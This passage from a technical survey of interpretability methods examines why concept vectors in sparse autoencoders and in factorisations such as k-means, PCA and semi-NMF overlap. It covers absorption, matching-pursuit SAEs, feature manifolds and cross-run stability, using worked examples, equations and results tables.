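| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | A cosine above 0.75 with that direction |

Some concepts can reasonably be active most of the time. For example, a language model always needs to track its position in a sentence to predict when a full stop will come.

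However, Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense concepts. They suspect that some of the unexplained ones are noisy mixtures of rarer concepts. Even when the network uses a dense subspace, the SAE's vectors may not line up with the separate signals inside it, because concepts that are always active together can be mixed without making the reconstruction worse.

Their findings are compatible with those of Zhang and Wang, because a concept can have a real function without having a single meaning. The context-binding concepts are the clearest example. In one text, one pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. When a language model judged whether steered text matched a concept, it found at most 5% of cases unclear if the examples came from the same text, but 53% to 80% if they came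 from other texts. Such a concept would probably do badly on DAME, which uses one explanation for all texts, even though the concept is useful.

### Training for more even use

Some researchers train SAEs in ways that make them use more of their dictionary. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, treats the problem as dividing a fixed number of activations between tokens and concepts. We can picture a table with a row for each token in a batch, a column for each concept, and the strength of their match in each cell. A top-k SAE keeps the k highest values in each row, so a concept that never ranks near the top of any row will die. A feature-choice SAE instead keeps a set number of the highest values in each column, so every concept is active on some tokens in every batch.

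A feature-choice SAE removes dead concepts by design. Ayonrinde reports none in dictionaries of 16 million and 34 million concepts. By comparison, 7% of concepts were dead in OpenAI's 16-million-concept SAE and 65% in Anthropic's 34-million-concept SAE. A feature-choice SAE can also use more concepts for tokens that are hard to reconstruct and fewer for easy ones.

The obvious way to set the quotas is to give every concept the same number of tokens, but this worked badly. Ayonrinde had found that firing frequencies in existing SAEs closely follow Zipf's law, which also describes how often people use different words. The concept at rank i gets a quota proportional to

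1/(i + β)^α

with α close to 1 and β about 6.8 for GPT-2 Small. The most common concept therefore fires about twice as often as the tenth and about 130 times as often as the thousandth. SAEs with these quotas preserved over 10% more of the language model's predictive performance than SAEs with equal quotas.

We can use this curve to estimate the effective number. The largest dictionary in Ayonrinde's experiments on GPT-2 Small had 24,576 concepts. If their shares of all firings follow the curve exactly, the effective number is about 3,400, or 14% of the total. A low effective number can therefore be normal, so it makes more sense to compare a dictionary with this curve than with perfectly even use.

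Ayonrinde applies the same idea to "dying" concepts, those in the least common quarter of concepts that also fire less than 60% as often as the curve predicts. An extra term in the training objective encourages them to reconstruct what the rest of the SAE misses. This helps underused concepts without pushing rare ones to become common.

However, the curve comes from trained SAEs, so it may partly reflect how they learn. Ayonrinde suggests that concepts active early in training receive more updates, become more useful and then activate even more often. The poor results with equal quotas are good evidence against perfectly even use, but they don't show that the unevenness of current SAEs is ideal.

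Quotas also control only how often a concept fires, not how strongly or in what direction. A concept with a small quota could still dominate the few inputs on which it fires. An SAE with more entries than it needs could fill the extra quotas by dividing one concept's inputs among several entries with similar decoder vectors. Zhang and Wang warn that training objectives that penalise dead concepts may favour this sharding.

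## The view that some overlap reflects real structure

Two concept vectors can overlap because the things they stand for are related. Every poodle is a dog, so a network may represent "poodle" with its vector for "dog" plus something that sets poodles apart. A dictionary that put the two at right angles would then misdescribe the network. A quantity that varies continuously, such as a year, may need several neighbouring vectors. On this view, overlap is a fault only when nothing in the network corresponds to it, and training a dictionary to avoid all overlap can make it less accurate.

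### Why general and specific concepts may share a direction

The interpretability researcher Kiho Park and colleagues proposed a geometric condition for hierarchies, which *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) summarises as the idea that making a concept more specific should not interfere with the general one. For dogs and poodles, the condition is

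(poodle − dog) · dog = 0

This condition makes the difference between the "poodle" and "dog" vectors perpendicular to "dog", which forces the two concepts to overlap. Multiplying out (poodle − dog) · dog = 0 gives poodle · dog = ‖dog‖², so the cosine between the two vectors is ‖dog‖/‖poodle‖. For example, if "dog" is (1, 0) and the difference is (0, 1), then "poodle" is (1, 1) and the cosine is 0.71.

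In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 44 vision and language models. They represented each concept by the average vector of its examples and took pairs of general and specific concepts, such as "mammal" and "dog", from WordNet. The two vectors in a pair had an average cosine of about 0.72, while the difference between them was roughly perpendicular to the general concept's vector. When two specific concepts shared the same general concept, their difference vectors had an average cosine of about −0.30. The pattern held at every layer.

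Two SAE concepts with a cosine of 0.72 can still differ substantially in meaning, although they exceed Zhang and Wang's 0.7 threshold for near-duplicates. If "dog" and "mammal" have a cosine of 0.72, removing the part of "dog" that lies along "mammal" leaves a vector 69% as long as the original. If the two vectors were only 10 degrees apart, the remainder would be 17% as long.

The pattern may partly come from averaging. If the vector for "mammal" is the mean of the vectors for "dog", "cat" and other mammals, the differences from "mammal" add up to zero. Their dot products with "mammal" therefore also sum to zero, and the differences point away from one another on average.

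*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies Park's method to artificial vectors based only on which words tend to occur together, and finds the same pattern as in the output word vectors of Google's Gemma. The pattern breaks down when the general concepts are shuffled. The overlap can therefore be real even if the network has no special mechanism for handling hierarchies.

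In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) found that Park's condition did not hold in language models for mathematical structures such as groups and rings. Vectors for closely related structures tended to be more similar, but simple statistics of the words in the texts captured this closeness equally well or better. So when two concepts overlap, we can't assume it is because one is a kind of the other.

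### How sparsity creates overlap through absorption

An SAE can also produce overlapping vectors when the underlying concepts are perpendicular. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed this by training an SAE with exactly four entries on a toy model of four mutually perpendicular concepts, each a vector of length 1 in a space of 50 dimensions. The first concept was active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always with strength 1.

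When the concepts were active independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. Chanin and colleagues then made the second concept active only when the first was, while keeping the second's overall frequency at 5%. For example, the first could be "starts with S" and the second "short", since the word "short" always starts with S. The SAE's entry for "starts with S" still had the right decoder vector, but it no longer fired on "short". Instead, the entry for "short" added both concepts' directions. This is called absorption, where the specific concept's entry also represents the general concept, and the general concept's own entry doesn't fire.

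The cause is the sparsity penalty, which adds up all activations. An input with two active concepts costs twice as much as an input with one, even if both concepts really are present:

| Input | Share of inputs | Activations without absorption | Activations with full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with S, but is not "short" | 20% | "Starts with S": 1 | "Starts with S": 1 |
| "Short" | 5% | "Starts with S": 1, "short": 1 | "Short": 1 |
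| Neither | 75% | None | None |
| Average total activation | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both solutions reconstruct every input exactly, so the SAE gains nothing by keeping the two concepts separate. Chanin and colleagues prove this more generally. Let g be the general concept's vector and s the specific one's, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The SAE reads the general concept with the encoder vector g − δs and gives the specific one the decoder vector s + δg. When both concepts are present, their activations are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

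(1 − δ)g + (s + δg) = g + s

The δ terms cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect for any δ. If both concepts are present on a fraction p of inputs and only the general one on a fraction q, the average penalty is

p(2 − δ) + q

which falls steadily as δ rises. The proof lets the decoder vector s + δg grow longer than 1. If we hold it to length 1, as standard SAEs do, the "short" entry needs an activation of 1.41 under full absorption. The average penalty in the toy model is then about 0.27, which is still below 0.30.

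The cosine between the two decoder vectors is δ/√(1 + δ²), which rises from 0 without absorption to 0.71 with full absorption. The value at full absorption is the same as the cosine between "dog" (1, 0) and "poodle" (1, 1). Under Park's condition, the vector for a specific concept is the general vector plus a perpendicular difference, and the absorbing entry has exactly this form.

A dictionary can therefore represent the same hierarchy in two ways. It can have one entry for "dog" and another for only what distinguishes poodles, in which case the entries are perpendicular and both are active on a poodle. Or it can have entries for "dog" and for the whole concept "poodle", which overlap because the second includes the first. "Dog" then has to stay inactive on poodles, or the reconstruction would count the shared direction twice. The "poodle" entry in this second dictionary makes sense on its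 own, but the "dog" entry misleads a reader because it fails to fire on some dogs, not because it overlaps with "poodle".

#### Partial absorption and a real example

Absorption can be incomplete. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general concept vary, its entry could still fire weakly alongside the specific one. With both concepts present at strength 1, the general entry had an activation of 0.22 and the specific one 1.27. When the general concept's strength fell to 0.75, its entry switched off. Absorption was also weaker when the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

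This makes absorption hard to distinguish from feature sharding. In the main toy model, the two entries have similar decoder vectors but different encoder vectors, and they never fire together, like an extreme pair of shards. With partial absorption, they fire together on only some inputs. Neither pattern is enough to establish the cause.

Chanin and colleagues found an example in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One entry fired on most words starting with S but not on "short", where an entry for variants of that word fired instead. They compared both entries with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise words starting with S. The "short" entry's decoder vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main entry's. However, it was about five times as active on "short" as the main entry was on other S words, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.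 Removing the "short" entry sharply reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Removing it had no significant effect once they had taken the probe's direction out of its vector, so the effect came from the shared direction.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. The "short" example also shows why a measure of overlap may miss absorption. In the toy model, absorption produces a cosine of 0.71, but an entry in a real dictionary can carry a general concept with much less overlap if its activation is large enough.

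### Picking concepts one at a time

If overlapping vectors can represent real relationships, it would be useful to allow them in the dictionary without using several similar ones to explain the same input. The matching-pursuit SAE of Costa and colleagues works in this way. It is based on matching pursuit, a sparse-coding algorithm from 1993, and processes an activation vector as follows:

1. Subtract a learned offset. The result is the first remainder.
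2. Take the dot product of the remainder with each concept vector, and pick the concept with the highest value.
3. Use this dot product as the concept's activation.
4. Multiply the concept vector by its activation and subtract the result from the remainder.
5. Return to step 2 until the SAE has made a set number of picks.

The reconstruction is the offset plus everything subtracted in step 4. MP-SAE uses the same vectors to pick concepts and to rebuild the input, so it has no separate encoder vectors.

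The earlier example of "dog" at 0 degrees, "puppy" at 10 degrees and "grass" at 90 degrees shows what this changes. Suppose the offset is zero and the input is 2 × "dog" + 1 × "grass", or (2, 1):

| Pick | Reading of "dog" | Reading of "puppy" | Reading of "grass" | Concept picked | Remainder afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.00 | 2.14 | 1.00 | "Puppy" | (−0.11, 0.63) |
| Second | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.63 | "Grass" | (−0.11, 0.00) |

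An encoder that kept the two highest readings from the first row would pick "puppy" and "dog", which are nearly the same, and miss the grass. Matching pursuit picks "grass" second because subtracting "puppy" also removes almost everything that "dog" could explain. A weakness of this greedy search is that it never corrects its first pick, which here was "puppy" even though the input contained "dog" instead.

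The reconstruction error cannot rise from one pick to the next. The remainder is perpendicular to the latest pick. It need not be perpendicular to earlier picks, although Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) report in *From Flat to Hierarchical* that it often nearly is.

#### Overlap in the dictionary and among active concepts

On handwritten digits, the concepts in MP-SAE's whole dictionary overlapped more than those in the standard SAEs' dictionaries, but the concepts it picked for one image overlapped less. The Babel function ranked the standard SAEs in the same order on both sets of concepts, with the ReLU SAE having the most overlap and the top-k SAE the least. One sentence in the appendix of Costa and colleagues' paper reverses the result for MP-SAE, but the main text and figure captions support the result described here.

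*From Flat to Hierarchical* reports the same result for four large vision models, using dictionaries with 25 times as many concept vectors as dimensions. Although its dictionary had more overlap, MP-SAE reconstructed the models' activations more accurately than the other SAEs did with the same number of active concepts.

The order in which MP-SAE picks concepts may explain why some overlap is useful. On the digits, the first concepts it picked tended to look like whole digits, while later ones looked like pen strokes that corrected the details. A dictionary can hold many similar versions of a zero because the algorithm needs only one of them for each image.

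*From Flat to Hierarchical* tests hierarchies directly using artificial data with 11 general concepts, three of which have three specific concepts each. The general and specific concepts are perpendicular, but concepts at the same level can overlap. When this overlap was small, standard and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption, with the vectors for specific concepts turning towards the general ones. A Matryoshka SAE kept the two levels apart but made specific concepts under the same general one point away from each other. Only MP-SAE recovered both kinds of relationship, though its results got worse when concepts at the same level were very similar. The data also suited its design, so this is better evidence that MP-SAE can recover such a hierarchy than that networks contain one.

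These results are a good reason to measure overlap both across the whole dictionary and among active concepts. The first measure reveals duplicates that never appear in the same explanation, such as shards. The second reveals whether one explanation includes the same thing several times. At the same order, the Babel function for the active concepts can never be higher than for the whole dictionary, because it uses a subset of the same cosines. It is therefore more useful to compare different SAEs on each measure than to compare the two measures with each other.

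Low overlap among active concepts doesn't show that they are meaningful, because MP-SAE's subtraction step makes it hard to pick two similar vectors, whatever they stand for. Low overlap also doesn't prevent the gaps that absorption causes. If a dictionary contains "dog" (1, 0) and "poodle" (0.71, 0.71), MP-SAE reconstructs the input (1, 1) with "poodle" alone, and "dog" stays inactive.

### Continuous quantities

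Days of the week, temperatures and years don't divide naturally into unrelated concepts. Researchers have found that networks often represent such quantities along a curve or surface, called a feature manifold. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters on low-dimensional curved manifolds, and each family of sparse concepts divides such a curve into segments. Gurnee and colleagues compare these concepts to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

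Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle to see how an SAE would represent a curve. They found that each entry covered a shorter arc when the SAE had more entries, a pattern they call tiling. If n vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are 360/n degrees apart, so the cosine between them is 0 for four vectors, 0.71 for eight and 0.97 for 24. A redundancy score would therefore rise as the SAE described the circle more finely, even though none of these vectors is an exact copy of another.

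Tiling a curve may still be wasteful. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most common feature was continuous and the others were either present or absent. An SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million features because it kept adding entries to the continuous one. This result depends on how quickly extra entries stop being useful. When the training points also varied in their distance from the centre, which Michaud and colleagues consider more realistic, the SAEs stopped benefiting after about two entries per dimension. For a circle, that would be four vectors pointing in perpendicular or opposite directions, which are not near-duplicates.

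#### Near-duplicates in trained SAEs

If tiling were common, many SAE concepts should have a very close neighbour. Michaud and colleagues looked for such neighbours in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each decoder vector's highest cosine with any other tended to be well above what random vectors would give, but few were extremely high, so most concepts had no near-duplicate by this strict measure. In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 concepts had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97.

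These pairs are poor evidence of tiling. In the one SAE of about 262,000 entries that Michaud and colleagues examined closely, every such neighbour was dead across more than 250 million tokens, so the pairs can't be dividing up a curve. Many of the surviving concepts fired on single digits or letters. The SAE may have begun to tile a curve during training before some of the entries died, but this is speculation. The finding also supports removing dead concepts before counting near-duplicates, as Zhang and Wang do.

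In an SAE for the image classifier Inception-v1, by contrast, a substantial fraction of the 7,680 concepts had a very similar neighbour. Michaud and colleagues note that these could be plain duplicates, which a penalty on the sum of activations does little to discourage. A high cosine similarity can therefore reflect tiling, duplication or leftovers from training, and only the concepts' activations can help distinguish these.

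#### Three ways to represent a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

| Pattern | Which concepts are active | Overlap between their vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The same small group for every point, in different amounts | Can be zero |
| Shattering | Nearly separate groups for different regions | Can be high or low |
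| Dilution | Many partly redundant concepts, with no small group that covers the whole curve | Can be high or low |

For example, two perpendicular vectors and their opposites can represent a circle. Every point is then a mixture of these four directions, as on a map with north, south, east and west. If the circle represents the days of the week, using seven vectors, one for each day, would split it into separate pieces.

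Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many concepts each needed to reconstruct known manifolds. As they expected from dilution, accuracy kept improving as they used more concepts, well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold occupies. To represent calendar years, most SAEs learned some concepts that fire on years with the same last digit and others that fire on years in the same decade. Someone who saw only a concept that fires on 1957, 1967 and 1977 would have trouble guessing that it helps to represent a timeline.

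This result only partly supports the argument for overlap. The SAEs used many concepts for one quantity, as the argument predicts, but some of those concepts were redundant even for representing that quantity. The structure of a quantity can therefore explain why a dictionary has several neighbouring vectors, but it doesn't show that all of them are necessary.

### Clusters among 32,000 visual concepts

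In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for structure across an entire dictionary. They trained an SAE with 32,000 concepts on DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and allowed about eight active concepts per image patch. They then compared the cosines between the dictionary's concepts with those of random vectors and of a Grassmannian frame, a set of vectors whose largest pairwise overlap is as small as possible. Training made the dictionary more coherent than either baseline. Most pairs overlapped only weakly, but some concepts formed tight clusters. They call this "structured redundancy" and suggest that it may help the model to specialise or to reuse concepts in combination.

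The best evidence for structure is that the clusters were related to tasks. Fel and colleagues used DINOv2's activations to classify images, mark the outlines of objects and estimate depth. For each task, the 100 most important concepts were more similar to one another than randomly chosen concepts were. The 50 most important for outlining objects all responded to edges and formed a visible cluster, but fired on different things, such as animal ears and the sides of towers. Merging these concepts because their vectors are similar could remove those distinctions.

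They also found pairs that pointed in nearly opposite directions and often had opposite meanings, such as white and black shirts. An absolute cosine would count these pairs as redundant.

The clusters may have other explanations. Fel and colleagues suggest that an SAE may place more entries in directions where activations vary a lot, since this reduces the reconstruction error most. Their SAE also required each concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations, which may make the vectors more similar than they would be in an unconstrained SAE. Concepts that were often active together were only slightly more likely to have similar vectors, with a correlation of 0.28, so being used together explains little of the overlap.

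### Treating a concept as a subspace

If one concept needs several vectors, we could treat the whole group as the concept. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) defines a concept as a set of possible values, such as a list of professions. It represents each concept by a subspace, which contains every weighted combination of a few basis vectors. A direction is the special case with one basis vector.

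If a concept is a subspace, many different sets of vectors can represent it. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a cosine of 0, and (1, 0, 0) and (0.98, 0.17, 0) have a cosine of 0.98, but both pairs span the same plane. The cosine within each pair reflects only the researcher's choice of basis, so redundancy has to be measured between subspaces.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides GPT-2's activation space into subspaces without using labelled examples. The method tries to reduce the mutual information between subspaces, which is how much knowing an activation's position in one subspace reduces uncertainty about its position in another. The estimated mutual information fell considerably during training. Researchers can interpret a subspace by finding inputs whose activations are similar within it, and most of the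 subspaces had a consistent meaning across inputs. The method allows any amount of overlap within a concept but requires different concepts to be distinct.

Fel and colleagues go further and suggest that a concept may be a bounded region. They describe an image patch as a sum of several mixtures, each of which places the patch among a few typical examples. A patch of a rabbit might be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. How close the patch is to each example would then matter more than how far it extends in any one direction.

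### Readers still need to know which entries belong together

Even if all the overlap in a dictionary reflects real structure, someone who reads the entries one by one can still draw the wrong conclusions. If ten concepts each cover part of a timeline, each may have a low importance score, and a reader could conclude that dates hardly matter to a prediction. If "starts with S" is inactive on "short", a reader could conclude that the model doesn't represent the word's first letter. Both mistakes are possible even when the dictionary reconstructs the activations perfectly, so readers still need to be told which entries are related and how.

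Cosine similarity can't reliably provide these groups. Bhalla and colleagues point out that concepts that capture a curve together may have perpendicular vectors, and that those that each cover part of it need not have similar ones. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with three concepts each for colours, days and temperatures. Neither the cosine of the decoder vectors nor the correlation between activation strengths recovered the three groups. They got much better results from the probability that one concept is active given that another is, and from a method from physics called the Ising model. The test covered only nine concepts, but it shows that similarity in direction doesn't always match group membership.

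The Ising model estimates the probability of each pattern of active and inactive concepts:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if concept i is active and −1 if it isn't, and hᵢ accounts for how often the concept fires. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two concepts fire together more than expected given the rest of the dictionary, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Concepts that capture a curve together should have positive values of Jᵢⱼ, and those that shatter it should have negative ones. Strong values of either sign can therefore identify a group, whereas counting how often concepts fire together would miss those that exclude each other.

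Bhalla and colleagues used this method to find groups of concepts without using labels. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. But they describe such grouping as a workaround, because many SAE concepts respond to more than one thing, which blurs the boundaries between groups.

Arranging a group of related concepts into a hierarchy also requires knowing which concept is the general one. The cosine between "dog" and "poodle" can't show this, because it is the same in either order. In Gangloff's experiments, the concept vectors reflected how closely two mathematical structures were related, but not which one included the other. The models did represent some of this information, since a classifier trained on their activations could tell whether an object was an instance of a structure. Labeling "dog" as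 the general concept therefore requires evidence beyond the overlap of the two vectors, such as whether every network input that shows a poodle also shows a dog. The SAE's activations may not settle this, because absorption can leave "dog" inactive on the inputs that show poodles.

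## Whether PCA, k-means or semi-NMF gives the least redundant concepts

PCA always does better than k-means or semi-NMF when we judge redundancy by the angles between concept vectors, because it requires those vectors to be perpendicular. It would do this even for random data, so we learn little about the concepts themselves from the comparison. K-means and semi-NMF have no such constraint, so their overlap depends on the data, the training procedure and the number of concepts. The results for semi-NMF are especially mixed. With 20 concepts per word, its word overlap was about a third that of k-means, but with 2,000 concepts it gave a more redundant dictionary than the standard SAEs in the same study.

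### How each constraint affects overlap

Suppose a layer's activation vector has only two numbers, and is (3, 1) for half of a set of dog photographs and (3, −1) for the other half. The first number could stand for "dog" and the second for fur length, positive for long and negative for short. With two clusters, k-means puts its centres at (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine similarity of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

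The mean of the data is (3, 0). If we subtract it from every photograph first, the centres become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their cosine is −1. K-means still groups the photographs in the same way, because subtracting one vector from every point doesn't change the distances between them, but the overlap score falls from 0.8 to its lowest possible value.

More generally, each centre is the data's mean m plus an offset aᵢ. If the mean has length M, and the offsets all have length A and are perpendicular to the mean, the cosine between two centres is

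(M² + aᵢ · aⱼ) / (M² + A²)

When the clusters are equally large, the offsets add up to zero, and the average cosine over all pairs is

(M² − A²/(k − 1)) / (M² + A²)

For 20 clusters, the average cosine between k-means centres is 0.89 if the mean is three times as long as the offsets, 0.47 if they are equally long, and −0.05 if the mean is zero. A high average cosine can therefore occur just because the activations lie far from the origin.

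The mean can also explain much of the word overlap that Parekh and colleagues found for k-means. A word with vector w gets the score w · m + w · aᵢ from centre i, and w · m is the same for every centre. In a dictionary for "dog", m is the average of thousands of vectors that all lead the model to write "dog", so w · m raises the same words in every centre's list. Subtracting the mean before decoding would probably reduce the overlap considerably without changing the clusters.

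PCA first subtracts the mean. In the example, it then needs only one concept vector, (0, 1), with an activation of 1 for long-haired dogs and −1 for short-haired ones. This dictionary has no redundancy, but its single entry covers two opposite properties, and no entry stands for "dog". PCA could find a "dog" direction if the data also included photographs without dogs, because the first number would then vary. In a dictionary for a single class, PCA avoids overlap partly by leaving out what all the inputs share.

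Semi-NMF doesn't subtract the mean or fix any angles. It only requires activations to be non-negative, which many dictionaries satisfy. Each of these three rebuilds both kinds of photograph exactly:

| Concept vectors | Cosine | How to rebuild (3, 1) | Total activation if the vectors have length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (3, −1) | 0.8 | 1 × (3, 1) | 3.16 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) | 4.24 |
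| (1, 2) and (1, −2) | −0.6 | 1.75 × (1, 2) + 1.25 × (1, −2) | 6.71 |

The reconstruction error is zero for all three dictionaries, but a penalty on the sum of the activations favours the one with the most overlap. The activations of unit vectors must add up to at least the length of the input they reconstruct, and they reach this minimum only if every active vector points in the same direction as the input. The penalty therefore pulls concept vectors towards the data points, and if the data points share a large mean, the concept vectors will share it too. An SAE with the same penalty can avoid this because its offset b can absorb the mean.

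A low cosine is not always an improvement, either. The vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) contribute 3.5 and −2.5 to the second coordinate, which mostly cancel. Non-negative activations prevent a dictionary from subtracting a concept, but two concepts that point in opposing directions can still cancel.

### Ten ImageNet classes

In their 2023 paper, Fel and colleagues tested PCA, k-means and NMF on ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 16,000 images per class. They factorised activations from the second-to-last layer of three image classifiers. To measure instability, they ran each method on different subsets of 1,000 images, paired up the concept vectors from different runs, and measured how much the paired vectors differed. The table gives the results for each classifier:

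| Measure | Classifier | PCA | NMF | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | EfficientNetV2 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Relative reconstruction error | ResNet50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Relative reconstruction error | MobileNetV2 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Share of activations at zero | EfficientNetV2 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Share of activations at zero | ResNet50 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
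| Share of activations at zero | MobileNetV2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Instability | EfficientNetV2 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Instability | ResNet50 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Instability | MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The order of the reconstruction errors follows from the constraints. For non-negative data, every k-means solution is also a valid NMF solution, so the best NMF can't have a larger error than k-means. PCA has no sign constraint and gives the smallest error. The experiment shows how large the gaps are. On ResNet50, NMF's error is only 0.03 higher than PCA's and 0.09 lower than that of k-means.

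PCA's instability has a simple cause. When activations vary almost equally in two directions, small differences between samples can rotate the concept vectors. Suppose the variances along two axes are 1.00 and 0.95, and the covariance in a sample is c. The angle θ between the first PCA vector and the first axis then satisfies

tan 2θ = 2c / (1.00 − 0.95)

In a sample of 1,000 images, c could easily be 0.03 or −0.03 even if its true value is zero. The PCA vector would be 25 degrees to one side of the axis or the other, so two samples could give directions 50 degrees apart.

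However, k-means and NMF may also get better instability scores because their concept vectors have only non-negative entries when the activations are non-negative. Unrelated non-negative vectors can be quite similar, so these methods can score well without finding the same concepts. If the entries are the absolute values of normally distributed random numbers, two unrelated vectors have a cosine of about 0.64, compared with near zero for two unrelated PCA vectors in ResNet50's 2,048 dimensions.

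If the instability score is one minus the average cosine, unrelated NMF vectors of this kind would score about 0.36 and unrelated PCA vectors about 1. The measured scores, 0.14 for NMF and 0.38 for PCA, are both a little under 40% of these values, so NMF's advantage would disappear. This comparison probably overstates the problem, because real NMF vectors often contain many zeros, which makes unrelated ones less similar. Each method still needs its own baseline, such as the average cosine between different concepts in the same dictionary.

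The researchers also checked whether the reconstructions resemble real activations. On ResNet50, PCA's reconstructions were further from real activations (0.36) than those of the other two methods (0.29 each), perhaps because PCA can produce negative values, which the layer never produces. They conclude that NMF offers the best trade-off across their scores. But none of the scores measures how much the concepts within a dictionary differ, so the study doesn't show which method gives the least redundant concepts.

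### Two thousand concepts from DINOv2

*Archetypal SAE* includes measures of overlap and uses much larger dictionaries. Fel and colleagues trained several methods on ImageNet activations from the image model DINOv2, with 2,000 concepts and about 90% of activations at zero. They left out PCA because its activations are not sparse, and k-means because it always uses exactly one concept. Because DINOv2's activations can be negative, they replaced NMF with semi-NMF and convex NMF, a related method that builds its concept vectors from data points.

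| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Coherence | Stable rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 84% | 0.71 | 0.84 | 86.8 | 363 |
| Top-k SAE | 90% | 0.54 | 0.73 | 141.6 | 372 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 90% | 0.54 | 0.56 | 128.0 | 371 |
| Semi-NMF | 67% | 0.93 | 0.999 | 5.4 | 186 |
| Convex NMF | 55% | 0.93 | 0.999 | 6.7 | 289 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89% | 0.93 | 0.97 | 5.9 | 310 |

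Semi-NMF's coherence of 0.999 means that at least two of its concept vectors are nearly identical, but coherence depends on only one pair. The stable rank gives information about the rest. If all k vectors have length 1, their squared singular values add up to k, and a stable rank of r means that the largest is k/r. The squared cosines of all pairs depend on the fourth powers of the singular values, so their average must lie approximately between

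1/r² − 1/k and 1/r − 1/k

Semi-NMF's lower limit of 0.034 corresponds to a typical cosine of at least 0.18, while the upper limits for the three ordinary SAEs correspond to at most 0.11. Random vectors in DINOv2's 768 dimensions would have a typical cosine of 0.036. Semi-NMF's overlap is therefore spread across the dictionary, not confined to a few near-duplicates.

The shared mean doesn't easily explain this, because the researchers standardised the activations first, which normally removes the mean. The training procedure may matter more. They trained semi-NMF by gradient descent with a penalty on the sum of the activations, and it explained only 67% of the variance. An SAE's concept vectors and non-negative activations are also a valid semi-NMF factorisation, so at the same sparsity the best possible semi-NMF must explain at least as much as the top-k SAE, which explained 90%. The training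 didn't find such a solution, either because it stopped at a poor one or because the penalty reduced the activations at the expense of accuracy. The coherence of 0.999 may therefore not apply to semi-NMF trained in other ways.

Semi-NMF's one clear advantage was its low "negative interference", which Fel and colleagues measured. This value is high when concepts with opposing vectors are often active together and partly cancel. It was 0.005 for semi-NMF and between 40 and 243 for the ordinary SAEs. The low value may be another effect of overlap, since vectors that mostly point in similar directions cannot cancel much.

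#### Stability across runs

For the stability scores in the table, Fel and colleagues trained each method four times, changing only the random seed. They then matched concepts one to one between runs to maximize the average cosine similarity. A score of 1 means every concept reappears exactly. The pattern was similar when they changed 5% or 10% of the data instead of the seed.

The researchers suggest that a score near 0.5 roughly means that half of the concepts reappear and half are new. The same average could also mean that every concept reappears but is considerably changed. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's concepts recur with a new seed. Common concepts with clear meanings tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary a lot.

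Redundancy can inflate stability. If a dictionary contained 2,000 copies of one vector, a second run that found the same vector would get a perfect score, even though both runs found only one concept. Semi-NMF's effective rank of 186 rules out this extreme case, but clusters of near-duplicates would still make it easier to find a close match. We could test this by removing near-duplicates from each dictionary before pairing the rest.

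#### How an archetypal SAE builds its concepts

Fel and colleagues designed the archetypal SAE to combine the accuracy of SAEs with the stability of older methods. An ordinary SAE can place its concept vectors anywhere in activation space, including directions where there are no data. An archetypal SAE requires each concept vector to be a weighted average of data points, with non-negative weights that add to 1. For example, weights of 0.75 on (3, 1) and 0.25 on (3, −1) give the concept vector (3, 0.5).

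Learning a separate weight for hundreds of millions of image patches would be impractical, so the researchers first used k-means to reduce the data to 32,000 cluster centres. The dictionary is then

D = WC + Λ

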